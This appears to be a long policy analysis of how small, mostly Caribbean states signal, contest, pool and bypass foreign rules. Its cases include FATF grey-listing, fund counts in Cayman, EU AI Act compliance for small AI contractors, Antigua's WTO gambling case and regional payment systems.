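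A state's compliance can work in the same way if outsiders can see it and take it as evidence about the state, and if it costs a careless state more than a careful one. The cost difference is plausible, since a careless state has to build its controls from nothing and loses the clients who came because nobody asked them questions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that being believed is worth $2 million a year to a small financial centre, and that the advantage lasts three years before rivals catch up. The reward is $6 million. Compliance costs a careful state $4 million and a careless one $9 million. The careful state complies and gains $2 million. The careless state would lose $3 million by complying, so it doesn't, and outsiders are right to treat compliance as a sign of quality. In general the signal separates the two when

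C(careful) < R < C(careless)

where R is the reward for being believed and C is the cost of complying.

If outsiders take 18 months to recognise what the state has done, only 18 months of advantage remain. The reward falls to $3 million, which is less than even the careful state's cost, and neither state complies. In this example, complying is worthwhile for the careful state only if recognition takes no more than a year.

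The signal also fails if the threat behind a rule is too strong. If a FATF listing would cost any state $10 million, even the careless state will spend $9 million to comply. Outsiders then can't use compliance to tell careful states from careless ones. Something like this seems to have happened with FATF's technical grades. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands both say they meet all 40 Recommendations, and FATF grey-listed both over how well their systems worked.

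Spence's argument also holds only if costs depend on the quality that outsiders cannot see, but much of the cost of compliance depends on a country's size. The same institutions may take a larger share of the budget of a careful island of 50,000 people than of a careless country of 50 million. A bank that took the larger country's compliance as a sign of careful government would be mistaken.

Spence also showed that beliefs can defeat a signal even where costs differ in the right way. If employers assume education is unrelated to productivity, nobody studies, and employers never discover that it could have helped them judge applicants. Employers can also come to expect different amounts of schooling from equally productive men and women. In IFC Review, Rohan Clarke, a former Jamaican diplomat, describes offshore centres' position in rather similar terms. Clarke complains that Caribbean centres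 get too little credit for setting up ownership registers and rules for seizing unexplained wealth. Clarke adds that Cayman did better in its evaluation than many large onshore centres, yet the Caribbean still has a bad reputation.

Clarke's evidence that the Caribbean's bad reputation is undeserved is ambiguous. In an international database of 566 cases of recovered assets, Clarke found only 11 instances of money moving into Caribbean jurisdictions. That could mean that little dirty money goes there, or that investigators seldom find it. But Clarke's proposed remedy, a regional "brand management strategy", suggests that compliance alone has not been enough to repair the region's reputation.

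### How quickly recognition came

FATF removed Cayman from the grey list in October 2023, Barbados in February 2024 and Jamaica in June 2024. None is a clear example of early compliance, because each finished its reforms under pressure after being listed. Jamaica missed the January 2022 deadline for its action plan, and FATF threatened in *Increased monitoring October 2023* (2023) to call for extra checks on Jamaican business unless the government made significant progress by the following February. The three cases still show how soon others act once FATF decides that a country has fixed its problems.

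Britain took Cayman off its list 39 days after FATF did, according to *The Cayman Islands comes off AML risk lists, signaling robust controls* (2023) by Walkers, a Cayman law firm. The EU took a little over three months. Other jurisdictions waited much longer, as the table shows. The table includes Panama because it left the grey list at the same meeting as Cayman, according to *International cooperation*, a page by the Finnish financial regulator, FIN-FSA. The dates for Barbados and Jamaica come from Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, and the EU's August 2025 date comes from RegFollower.

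| Jurisdiction | Off FATF's grey list | Off the EU list | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | October 2023 | February 2024 | 3 months |
| Panama | October 2023 | August 2025 | 21 months |
| Barbados | February 2024 | August 2025 | 17 months |
| Jamaica | June 2024 | August 2025 | 13 months |

Barbados finished four months after Cayman but waited 14 months longer than Cayman had for the EU to act. FATF had delisted Barbados and the United Arab Emirates at the same meeting, and the EU dealt with the two together, so when the European Parliament objected to clearing the Emirates, Barbados was held up too. The longer wait had little to do with how well Barbados supervised its banks. In July 2025 Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, was still complaining that groups in the Parliament were blocking the change "for reasons unrelated to the domestic situation in Barbados and Jamaica",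 as the Jamaica Observer (2025) reported. The Parliament let it through the next day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1184* (2025) removed eight jurisdictions at once. The Commission said it cleared those that FATF had delisted since the previous update because they had completed FATF's action plans.

WiredJA calls the episode institutional racism and argues that the EU treats strategically important countries faster. The waiting times don't fit that argument very well, since the Emirates waited exactly as long as Barbados, and Cayman, a Caribbean island, got through quickly. Unlucky timing explains more of the pattern. But a finance minister deciding whether to comply early would find bad luck nearly as discouraging as prejudice. The delay affected only European business, but Barbados waited about as long for that part of the reward as the careful state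 in the example, for which complying was no longer worth the money.

### Whether Cayman won business

Cayman has the best figures of the three, because its regulator publishes a count of investment funds every quarter. Its mutual funds are open-ended, so investors can take their money out, while its private funds are closed-ended. The counts below come from the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority's *Mutual Funds, Private Funds and Mutual Fund Administrators* (2022), Mondaq's *Investments and Security Figures Q3 2024* and Radio Cayman's *Cayman fund registrations climb above 31,000 in first half of 2026* (2026). The private-fund figure for September 2023 is calculated from Mondaq's growth rate for the following year, and the last mutual-fund figure is the total minus private funds.

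| | December 2020, before the listing | September 2023, just before removal | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | 11,896 | 13,008 | 13,013 |
| Private funds | 12,695 | about 16,540 | 18,132 |

In the 33 months when Cayman was on the grey list or about to join it, the number of mutual funds there grew by 9% and the number of private funds by 30%. In the 33 months after FATF cleared it, Cayman added five mutual funds, and the number of private funds grew by just under 10%.

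The growth in fund numbers doesn't show that grey-listing is good for business. Private funds have had to register only since 2020, so some of the early growth may be existing funds that signed up late. Cayman Compass attributes the rise in private funds to worldwide demand for private credit (lending by funds instead of banks), which rises and falls independently of grey-listing. The counts also don't measure the funds' size, and estimates of the money in them don't help. Walkers gave about $8.5 trillion around the time of the delisting, and *Cayman fund registrations increase 40% since 2020* (2026), from the industry association Cayman Finance, gave $16 trillion two years later, but the two probably measure different things. Still, if FATF's approval had drawn many new funds to Cayman, the counts should show some sign of it, and they show none.

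FATF's listing of the British Virgin Islands in June 2025 provides another rough test. If clients choose the more compliant of two neighbours, some business should have moved from there to Cayman. The number of private funds in Cayman grew by 3.0% over the following year, based on the starting count in Mondaq's *Investments and Security Figures Q3 2025*. It had grown by 3.4% in the year to September 2024, when both places were off the list. The number of mutual funds fell slightly. The test is weak because the British Virgin Islands mostly registers companies and Cayman mostly funds, and moving either takes time.

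Walkers does report one kind of business coming back: securitisation vehicles (companies that hold bundles of loans and sell investors a share of the income). European law barred EU institutions from setting up new ones in Cayman while it was on the EU's list, and Walkers says affected vehicles were "now already returning". But the firm wrote this before the EU had actually removed Cayman, so it cannot have been describing much more than plans. It also says the great majority of vehicles had no European connection and had never been affected. In any case, European institutions could return because the ban had been lifted, without having changed their opinion of Cayman.

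The claimed benefits for Barbados and Jamaica are mostly forecasts that ministers made on the day of delisting. If delisting restores only 40 to 70% of lost inflows, as one estimate suggests, it is optimistic to expect even a full recovery.

### Those who complied before any listing

Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu offer a fairer test because they complied in the early 2000s, before FATF listed them. Sharman and Mistry could not find benefits to match the costs. Early compliance also did not protect the three countries permanently, since FATF grey-listed Vanuatu in 2016 and Mauritius and Barbados in 2020.

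Bermuda is a better example of compliance accompanying commercial success, though the success may explain the compliance as much as the other way round. It has some 64,000 people, has never been on a FATF list, and is one of the world's main centres for reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers. Since 2016 the EU has recognised Bermuda's insurance rules as equivalent to its own, so European insurers can deal with Bermudian reinsurers on much the same terms as with European ones. But large insurers moved to Bermuda in the 1980s and 1990s, before FATF began judging small states, and a rich centre with a reputation to protect can more easily afford good supervision.

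Belize fits Brown's argument badly. Brown writes that the country lost 87% of its correspondent banking relationships when it was grey-listed in 2011, and presents its strong 2025 evaluation as a turnaround. But the closures came in 2015 and 2016, and every bank had correspondents again by 2017, eight years before the evaluation, so the evaluation cannot have brought them back.

The wider data give some support to the claim about avoiding exclusion. Correspondent banks withdrew most from countries that FATF repeatedly named as high-risk, but better grades made no clear difference within the Caribbean. A government therefore benefits from avoiding the high-risk label but seems to gain little from improving its grades further.

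The claim that complying early is cheaper also has support. The new rules cost Vanuatu's Australian-linked banks little because they already had international customer checks. However, their parent groups had done that work, and a local law firm had no parent group to do the same.

*Signalling the Private Sector*, a 2025 conference paper by Potz-Nielsen, helps explain why governments comply early despite this record. It argues that states adopt anti-money-laundering rules mainly to impress private investors and only secondarily to catch criminals. Initial results from comparing membership in these regimes with foreign investment flows suggest that governments seek the investment even when compliance is expensive for their markets. This is evidence about governments' motives, and investors may not act on even a sincere and expensive signal.

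### When stricter rules put investors off

*How do anti-money laundering systems affect FDI flows across the globe?* (Ofoeda, Agbloyor and Abor, 2022) tests whether better controls attract foreign direct investment, using data on 165 countries from 2012 to 2018. It measures controls with the Basel AML Index, reversed so that 10 is the best score. About two-thirds of a country's score depends on its anti-money-laundering framework, and the rest on factors such as corruption, financial transparency and political risk.

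The method tries a series of cut-off scores, each dividing the countries into two groups, and keeps the one that best fits the data, which was 3.381. Below that cut-off, a one-point better score was associated with roughly twice as much investment, and above it, with 58% less (the coefficients, on a logarithmic scale, are 0.708 and −0.869). The average score was 4.17, so the typical country had already passed the point where improvement stopped helping. *Foreign direct investment, anti‐money laundering regulations and economic growth* (Ofoeda, Agbloyor and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, reports a similar turning point for economic growth.

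Better controls went with more investment at every level in Africa, but with less at every level in the 25 offshore financial centres. Ofoeda and colleagues explain that investors use offshore centres partly for their secrecy and leave when transparency rules remove it. If so, a centre that complies loses the clients who wanted secrecy and gains investment only if enough careful clients replace them, which these figures suggest does not happen.

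The direction of the offshore result is believable, but the estimated sizes are not. One of the offshore coefficients implies that a one-point improvement would eliminate more than 99.9% of a centre's investment. A simpler model without a cut-off gives a fall of about 43%, which is still very large. "Excessive" rules are also an odd explanation for a turning point at 3.4 out of 10. And much of the investment recorded in offshore centres only passes through holding companies there, so a centre that loses it may lose some fees but few jobs. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that stricter controls reliably attract money to the kind of small state most likely to advertise them.

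### What an AI firm can show its clients

Signalling should be easier with AI than in finance because the EU's AI Act applies to individual firms. A careful company can at least try to show that it complies, even if its home country has weak oversight.

The most obvious signal is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor checks that the firm assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. Dawgen Global recommends the standard partly because it fits alongside the security and quality systems many firms already run. A client in Munich can recognise the certificate at once. But the audit covers the firm's procedures and doesn't establish that its CV-screening tool treats applicants fairly. The certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, for which the EU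 is relying on its own standards.

It is less certain that early compliance costs a careless firm more than a careful one. The careless firm has to create records that the careful firm mostly has already, but consultants can narrow that gap by selling both firms the same templates and coaching before the audit. The better consultants are at getting any firm through, the less a client can learn from a certificate, so consultants who advertise compliance as a way to stand out also help weaken the signal.

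A conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Providers of recruitment tools do this check themselves. Writing a false assessment is easy, so a client's reason to believe one should be that the provider risks a fine if caught lying. A German regulator can fine a provider in Poland much more easily than one in Kingston, so a client may reasonably trust the Polish firm's paperwork more, even if the two documents are identical. A Kingston company that only licenses its tool from a supplier has no assessment of its own to show. It can pass on the supplier's, but so can every competitor that uses the same tool.

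A promise to pay may work better than either document. The Royal Swedish Academy gives used-car dealers' guarantees as an example of how sellers overcome buyers' ignorance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contractor promises its German client €100,000 if its AI breaks the rules, in return for a contract worth €10,000 in profit. A careful firm with a 2% chance of having to pay expects the promise to cost €2,000, so it gains. A careless firm with a 30% chance expects it to cost €30,000, so it would lose by making the promise. The cost depends on the quality the client can't see, as it must in Spence's theory. But a company with 12 employees may not have €100,000, and the client knows that. The company would need an insurer to back the promise, and the insurer would want to inspect the AI first.

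Good paperwork can also help a firm avoid exclusion, even if it doesn't persuade anyone that the firm is better than its rivals. In the earlier example, the retailer dropped a €100,000 contract because a Jamaican contractor saved it €10,000 a year but cost €20,000 more to check. If the contractor hands over a complete file, with the tool's documentation, a record of human oversight and a short legal opinion, the retailer doesn't have to pay its own lawyers for that work. If this cuts the extra checking to €8,000, the retailer keeps the contract. For small AI contractors, the claim that early compliance helps them avoid exclusion is much more convincing than the claim that it helps them stand out.

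### What a state can show

A government that wants to advertise its AI rules cannot do so by passing an evaluation or staying off a blacklist, because neither exists for AI. It can publish a strategy, which raises its score in readiness rankings, but a careless government can do that about as easily as a careful one. The United Nations Development Programme's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) suggests that Trinidad and Tobago could become a regional reference point for trusted AI if it keeps up its current work. The agency is the government's partner in that work, so its view is not impartial. The country's data-protection law still has no working regulator, and a European client that checked would probably notice that before it noticed the strategy.

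Data protection offers an example of a believable national signal. The European Commission's approval of a country's data protection, called an adequacy decision, is public. It is hard to fake because the Commission examines how the law works in practice as well as its text, and the Commission must review each decision at least every four years. The main advantage for the country is that clients don't have to take the signal on trust, because the decision itself spares them the special contract clauses they would otherwise need. European recognition of Bermuda's insurance rules works the same way.

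The small places that have obtained an EU adequacy decision are mostly well-off neighbours of the EU with long-standing ties to it. Barbados passed a privacy law modelled closely on Europe's in 2019 and was still without a decision six years later. The Commission chooses whom to assess, and in 2017 it said it would consider the volume of trade and data, the political relationship, and whether a country was a pioneer that others in its region might follow. An island can do little about its volume of trade, but it can be a pioneer. This is about the only point in the European system where going first helps a small state, and the benefit is slow and uncertain.

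The AI Act has no equivalent of a data adequacy decision for countries. The closest is an agreement that lets a country's laboratories certify some high-risk systems, which matters to very few firms. A Caribbean government that wanted to help its AI contractors win European work would therefore probably do better to seek data adequacy, which also covers the CVs they handle, than to pass an AI law.

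### What the EU's delay did to early preparers

The October 2025 article that carried Chan's advice to prepare early also mentioned that the heads of more than 40 large European companies were asking for a two-year pause in enforcement. By the next summer they had most of what they wanted, and the duties for recruitment tools had been postponed by sixteen months, to December 2027.

An exporter that had prepared for the original date gained nothing during the sixteen-month delay, because clients had no legal reason to ask about compliance. The delay also reduced its later advantage by giving rivals sixteen more months to catch up before anyone compared them. If a firm faced the same figures as the careful state above, its reward would fall from 6 to about 3.3, below its cost of 4. The firm also has to keep its records up to date in the meantime, and it will very likely replace its AI tool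 before the end of 2027, which would mean redoing part of the work.

The delay also weakens the claim that early compliance saves money. Dawgen Global is right that a rushed job usually costs more. But suppose, with invented figures, that preparing now costs €40,000 and rushing later costs €50,000. Waiting is cheaper on average if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the firm will never need the work, because lawmakers have dropped the duty or the client has gone. After 2026, few exporters would put the chance much lower than that. Still, the EU did not postpone the bans on certain practices or the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, so a firm that prepared early for those wasted nothing.

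Financial standards also change while small states are trying to meet them, and Clarke complains of "constantly shifting compliance goalposts". But FATF's changes nearly always add requirements, so early work still counts towards the next evaluation. The EU's 2026 changes to its AI rules mostly reduced or delayed requirements, which rewards those who waited.

### Skills as a reason to start early

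Defenders of early compliance can reply that the work teaches useful skills, whatever clients think of it. Spence left this benefit out to show that a signal could work even if studying were useless, and the Royal Swedish Academy notes that people have more reason to study if it also makes them more productive. Suppose the skills are worth $2 million to the careful state in the example. Even with recognition 18 months late, its total gain is $5 million and its cost is $4 million, so it complies. If nobody ever recognises its effort, the skills must be worth $4 million to cover the cost.

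Early compliance measures may well be worthwhile in themselves, if they are the right ones. Participants in UNDP's programme in Trinidad and Tobago singled out public purchasing as a way to control AI before any law exists. Officials who have learned to ask suppliers how they tested a system, what happens when it fails and who is responsible for its mistakes can protect patients in a public hospital even if the EU never enforces its rules. UNDP argues that this has to come early, because accountability is much harder to add once a system is part of how a government makes decisions.

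Filling in the EU's technical documentation is a narrower skill, and it is of little use if the EU rewrites the form. A data-protection office with one to five technical staff also loses skills when people leave. A bank will try to hire the official who understands AI audits, though the country loses little if the bank is on the same island.

The reply is weakest for the kind of early compliance that consultants most often sell. In Vanuatu, donors paid for outside advisers to do much of the technical and legal work, and such advisers take most of what they have learned with them when they go home. A company in Kingston that buys a finished compliance file can show it to its German client. If the company also wants the skills, one of its employees has to do much of the work with the consultant, which takes longer and will probably produce a less polished file.

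## How small states have contested, pooled and bypassed foreign rules

Small states have also contested foreign rules, pooled the work of applying them and looked for ways to bypass them. They have tried to change or overturn rules through argument, lawsuits and lobbying, which has won them several arguments but almost no money. They have shared the cost of applying rules by giving the job to an institution that several states share, and this has worked where governments gave the joint body real powers. They have also tried to get the same services by routes the rules do not reach, but the routes around correspondent banks so far carry only a small part of the payments these economies need to make.

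### The OECD's tax-haven list

The small states' biggest success came in a dispute over tax. In June 2000 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens, many of them Caribbean islands. The OECD gave them about a year to promise changes to their tax systems, or its member governments would take "defensive measures" against them. J. C. Sharman describes the dispute in *Havens in a Storm* (2006).

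The listed governments had nothing to threaten the OECD with, so they accused it of hypocrisy. Switzerland and Luxembourg, two OECD members famous for bank secrecy, had declined to endorse the project but were not on the list. The Commonwealth gave the small states a forum, and after a meeting in Barbados in January 2001 the OECD was negotiating with them as a group. Sharman argues that the accusation worked because the OECD cannot punish anyone itself. Its influence depends on governments seeing it as an impartial body of experts, and the list was damaging that reputation.

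The rival explanation for the OECD's retreat is the change of government in Washington. In May 2001 the new US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, said the United States would not support efforts to dictate other countries' tax rates. Later that year the OECD stopped demanding that havens end their special tax breaks for foreigners. It asked only for transparency and exchange of information, and put off sanctions until its own members faced the same ones. The two explanations are hard to separate because the havens' allies had also been lobbying in Washington.

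The victory lasted about eight years, until the G20 governments backed a new campaign after the 2008 financial crisis and tax havens hurried to sign information-exchange agreements. Barbados, Bermuda and The Bahamas have since introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals, the minimum rate in an OECD-led agreement of 2021. Still, those eight years were valuable to governments that relied on the industry for a good part of their budgets.

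A similar campaign over AI would work only against a rule-maker that depends on its reputation for fairness. The EU depends little on that reputation, because it controls access to its own market even if Barbados objects to the AI Act.

### Antigua's case against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda brought a legal case against a power of that kind, the United States. In 2001 Antigua had about 70,000 people and 93 licensed online gambling businesses, which employed 1,900 of its people, more than any other industry except tourism. American prosecutors treated the businesses' sales to Americans as crimes, and in March 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl 2009) follows the case through its main rulings.

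In 1994, before the first online casino opened, the United States promised to open its market in "other recreational services". A WTO panel held that this covered online gambling, even if American negotiators had not intended it to. The United States replied that its laws protected public morals. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, accepted that the laws were necessary for that purpose. But it found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies equally, because American companies could take online bets on horse races.

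After its victory, Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year, nearly three times its GDP, while the United States proposed $500,000. The arbitrators settled on $21 million a year. They first estimated Antigua's yearly loss at $304 million from revenue data and $196 million from employment data. They reduced both figures because Antigua's share of the region's online gambling had fallen by almost half, then kept only the 11% that represented horse racing. After an allowance for growth, the two estimates came to $23 million and $18 million.

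Antigua has collected none of the award. The WTO does not impose fines, as the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) pointed out after the ruling. Antigua had won permission to stop protecting American copyrights, patents and trademarks up to the value of the award. It asked for the final authorisation in January 2013 but had not used it by mid-2014, according to IP-Watch (2014), and has tried to negotiate instead. IP-Watch (2017) reported that the United States offered about $2 million in November 2016. Antigua put its losses above $200 million at the time. American officials complained of Antigua's "extreme demands", according to the Jamaica Observer. Governments from Africa, the Caribbean and Asia were still urging a settlement in 2023, Antigua News (2023) reported. The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to Wilkinson (2026).

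Antigua has good reasons not to use its permission. Doing so would require new legislation and a way to value the films and software that people copied. It would also annoy the United States, which sent a third of Antigua's tourists when Wohl was writing.

Larger economies got more without bringing a case. When the United States withdrew its commitment to open its gambling market in 2007, WTO rules obliged it to compensate other members. It settled with the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia by promising to keep markets open in other services, including warehousing and postal services.

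A WTO case over AI would start from a weaker position than Antigua's. The AI Act puts the same main duties on EU and foreign providers, so Antigua's winning argument would work, if at all, only against something narrow, such as the duty on foreign providers to appoint a representative. American export controls would be harder to challenge, because WTO rules make an exception for national security. The WTO's Appellate Body has also stopped working, because the United States has blocked the selection of its judges for six years, most recently for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges. The EU and some other members have set up a substitute, but it works only between those that join.

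### Barbados asks Congress for help

In September 2022 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, testified about de-risking to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Statement by the Honourable Mia Amor Mottley* (2022), she blamed FATF's lists for making small countries' accounts unprofitable to serve. She asked the US Treasury, which takes part in FATF's decisions, not to support listing a country when doing so would harm development and there was no evidence that the country endangered the global financial system. She also wanted a law requiring American banks to explain why they close an account.

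Her account of the costs is sound, but a table in her statement is hard to reconcile with blaming the lists. Bermuda, which has never been on a FATF list, lost 68% of its foreign banking counterparties between 2011 and 2020, the largest share among the 12 countries and territories in the table. Belize came second at 51%, and it was also unlisted when its banks lost most of their accounts. The request for explanations has better support, because unexplained closures made replacements harder to find in Belize.

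The hearing produced few measurable results. The committee considered two bills, one on consulting Caribbean stakeholders and one on improving a State Department report that banks use to judge countries, according to Hill Heat's *When Banks Leave* (2022). Neither seems to have become law. The Treasury published its de-risking strategy the following April, but Congress had ordered it well before Mottley spoke.

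Caribbean governments would be more likely to succeed in lobbying on AI if they asked for something small and specific. They could ask Washington to exempt hospitals from any future export control on AI models, or to keep small orders of chips free of licences. American officials have already shown they are willing to make an allowance for small orders, since they included one in the now-withdrawn AI diffusion rule.

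### What FATF changed

In February 2021, the year before Mottley's testimony, FATF began to study the harm its standards might cause. Its *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) found, as the US Treasury later did, that profitability was the main driver of de-risking, and described anti-money-laundering rules as a related factor. It also found that the standards required strict checks where risks were high but made simpler checks optional where risks were low, which may have discouraged governments from allowing the simpler checks.

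*Good Intentions*, a study by the British security think tank RUSI, predicted that FATF would be unwilling to make the reforms the study pointed to. This was too pessimistic, as FATF revised its rules on charities in 2023, according to its *Mitigating Unintended Consequences*, and two larger changes followed.

In 2024 it changed which countries it considers first for listing. Under the criteria in FATF (2024), a country with poor enough grades now goes forward for review if it meets any of three conditions:

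- it is a FATF member;
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks;
- its broad money, roughly cash plus bank deposits, exceeds $10 billion.

Under its new rules, FATF leaves countries that the United Nations classes as least developed out of the process that can lead to listing, unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. Even then, they can get two years to improve before being listed. FATF expects the changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

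The Caribbean gains less than this suggests. Haiti is the only least developed country in CARICOM. Mottley told Congress that Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and the Turks and Caicos Islands had escaped listing in the fourth round because their money supply was small. All but Saint Lucia are high-income on recent World Bank classifications, so a small money supply no longer protects them. It still protects middle-income islands such as Dominica and Grenada. Income is a reasonable guide to whether a government can pay investigators, but Guernsey's unfinished hiring shows that a rich island may still struggle to find them. Tom Keatinge of RUSI also wants FATF to hold international financial centres to higher standards, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). That would add to the burden on Cayman and the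 British Virgin Islands.

FATF's February 2025 revisions require countries to allow and encourage simplified checks where risks are lower. FATF (2025) also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout its standards, and told supervisors to consider what a bank already does to control a risk, so that banks don't do more than they need to. A bank in Grenada could therefore ask a market vendor for less paperwork when opening a small savings account.

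The revisions help much less with that bank's account in New York, because the correspondent follows American law and judges for itself whether the account is profitable. The BVI Financial Services Commission's *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025) explains to local firms that simplified checks also depend on someone having assessed the risk as low. In a small administration, that assessment adds work for the same few officials.

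There is no evidence that Caribbean lobbying caused these changes. When FATF explained the listing criteria, it stressed the least developed countries, most of which are in Africa, so Caribbean governments were probably among many making the same complaint.

### Sharing a regulator

CFATF, the Caribbean anti-money-laundering body, is a limited form of pooling. It gives its members a joint voice at FATF but doesn't save them much work, because each country still needs its own laws and financial intelligence unit.

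The Eastern Caribbean has gone much further. Eight countries and territories with roughly 620,000 people in total share a currency, a supreme court and the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, and five of them share a telecoms regulator. If the eight set up a ten-person AI unit together, it would employ one official for every 62,000 residents, compared with one for every 5,000 if Saint Kitts and Nevis set up the same unit alone. Even with this pooling, the currency union's banks still faced sharp rises in correspondent banks' fees.

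The Caribbean AI Task Force proposes a similar approach for all of CARICOM. It wants common definitions of terms such as "high-risk AI" and shared oversight bodies that would pool specialists and assess risks for every member. It also wants compatible laws, so that a company could build an AI service in one member state and sell it in another without facing contradictory rules.

A common law would also help keep suppliers. In the earlier example, an AI company earned $10 a year per resident and would have left Saint Kitts and Nevis rather than spend $1 million complying with that country's AI law. If the eight Eastern Caribbean members shared one law, the company would earn $6.2 million a year across them and would stay. Small states could then write a rule for local conditions with less fear of losing the product.

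No such law or shared AI regulator exists yet. The Task Force's table of other organisations lists only two binding joint instruments on AI, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty. The African Union has a strategy, and the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN has voluntary guidance. The Task Force nonetheless complains that CARICOM is the only regional bloc of comparable standing without a binding instrument.

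The lack of powers is more serious. The Task Force leaves the costing to other institutions and suggests building on existing regional bodies, such as the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, which cannot inspect or fine an AI company. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank works because its members signed a treaty that gave it the sole right to issue their money. CARICOM governments have been slow to hand over comparable powers. Most members still don't use the Caribbean Court of Justice, which opened in 2005, as their final court of appeal.

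### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. CARICOM's 14 independent members have about 0.2% of the world's people but make up 7% of the UN's membership, so they have far more formal weight there than in Brussels or Washington. The Dialogue lets governments compare approaches but does not make binding rules.

There seems to be no record of a common CARICOM position at the meeting. Without an agreed regional framework, the members would have had little to put in one. The Task Force calls Caribbean states "functionally absent" from the institutions that write the world's AI rules. A seat in Geneva changes that only slightly, because the rule that worries the company in Kingston comes from the EU.

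Small states may get more from the UN's published work. A UN scientific panel's preliminary assessment of AI's risks, released the same month, gives small governments expertise that none of them could afford alone. A UN white paper, also from July, describes ways to make different countries' AI rules work together without making them identical. The Task Force based its proposals for common definitions and compatible laws on that paper.

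### A payment link that still needs dollars

Caribbean central banks are trying to bypass correspondent banks with the CARICOM Payment and Settlement System (CAPSS). Today, a shop in Barbados that owes money to a supplier in Trinidad normally needs US dollars to pay. With CAPSS, the shop would pay in Barbados dollars and the supplier would receive Trinidad and Tobago dollars almost at once. The central banks would settle between themselves afterwards, still in US dollars (Monteiro, 2026, *The Caribbean’s Payment Rail Moves to Pilot*).

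The link could reduce the number of dollars the region needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one week Barbadians owe Trinidadians $10 million and Trinidadians owe Barbadians $4 million. If the central banks settle only the difference, they need $6 million instead of $14 million. Trinidad and Tobago sells its neighbours much more than it buys from them, which limits the saving.

Only about 8% of CARICOM's goods exports go to other members, and the link does not help an importer in Belize City who owes money in Miami. Cheaper payments may not increase regional trade much either. Monteiro cites IMF research from May 2026 finding that banking links raise trade within CARICOM less than half as much as they do globally.

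Progress has been slow. CARICOM's central banks chose an African system as their model in October 2023, and a test payment between Barbados and The Bahamas went through without dollars in February 2025. Monteiro reported in October 2026 that CAPSS had entered its pilot phase in 11 jurisdictions. But when the governors met in Belize City on 19 and 20 November, they had not yet approached the banks that might take part, according to St. Martin News Network's *67th Bi-Annual Meeting of CARICOM Central Bank Governors*. They also endorsed developing a roadmap for connecting the region's payment systems. In *Caribbean Central Banks Back Payment Link*, Santos (2026) suggests that the roadmap could cut reliance on New York banks, which is plausible for trade within the region.

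CAPSS would also put more weight on the central banks' own dollar accounts, which correspondents can close too, as Belize's central bank found.

Pooling international payments might do more for payments to Miami. Mottley said in her statement that Caribbean governments would explore this to make the payments more profitable for correspondents, or would explore supporting a US-regulated bank that specialises in small states. In the earlier example, a correspondent earned $60,000 a year from a small bank's account and spent $80,000 checking it. If three such banks sent their payments through one shared institution, the correspondent would earn $180,000 a year and make a profit, before any penalties, as long as the checks cost less than that. The shared institution would have to persuade correspondents that its own checks were good, as the British intermediary in Belize did.

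### Digital currencies and stablecoins

Several Caribbean central banks issued digital versions of their own currencies. The Bahamas did so in 2020, among the first in the world, and the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank followed with DCash a year later. DCash stopped processing new transactions for two months in 2022, and the bank discontinued it in February 2026, according to *Caribbean Central Banks Ditch CBDCs for Fast Payment Systems* (Wirtz, 2026). Jamaica's version has 310,443 registered users, about 11% of the population, but the central bank offered the first 100,000 about $16 each to join.

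Even a popular digital currency of this kind would not have replaced correspondent banks, because a supplier in Miami doesn't want to be paid in Bahamian dollars, whether digital or not.

Central banks are now turning to instant transfers between ordinary bank accounts, which mostly help with domestic payments. Barbados launched its system in June 2026. A month later, its central bank was urging financial institutions to fix late salary payments and other delays (Cumberbatch, 2026, *Central Bank urges financial institutions to address BiMPay issues*).

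Stablecoins are a more serious alternative, because the supplier in Miami might accept a token worth one US dollar. The importer could then pay even if every correspondent had dropped Belizean banks. But whoever sells the importer tokens for Belize dollars needs US dollars to buy more, so stablecoins don't relieve a shortage of US dollars. The US government also keeps much of its control, because a 2025 American law requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Mottley warned Congress that de-risking was already driving business to unregulated crypto exchanges, which a small regulator would then have to supervise.

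Small states can bypass foreign AI providers more easily than the dollar because they can run open-weight models themselves, though engineers to do this are scarce. A regional service that shared servers and a support team among several islands' hospitals would ease the shortage, but none seems to exist. Exporters can instead look for clients outside the EU. Jamaica's outsourcing industry, which the Task Force says provides about 60,000 jobs, mostly serves clients in North America, where the EU's rules normally do not apply.

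### The argument for separate deals

Regional projects are slow. CARICOM, for example, has to reconcile Jamaica's interest in call centres with Guyana's in oil and Haiti's in basic security. A small state might do better by making its own arrangements with a large power or an AI company. Bermuda, Cayman and Mauritius stayed off the OECD's list in 2000 by making commitments before it was published, while other states were listed and had to work to be removed. Bermuda later won EU recognition of its insurance rules on its own. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, began working with OpenAI in 2023 to improve its models' Icelandic, and in 2025 it agreed with Anthropic to try out Claude with teachers across the country. Iceland's size probably helped, because a company can offer a trial to a whole small country cheaply and get good publicity from it.

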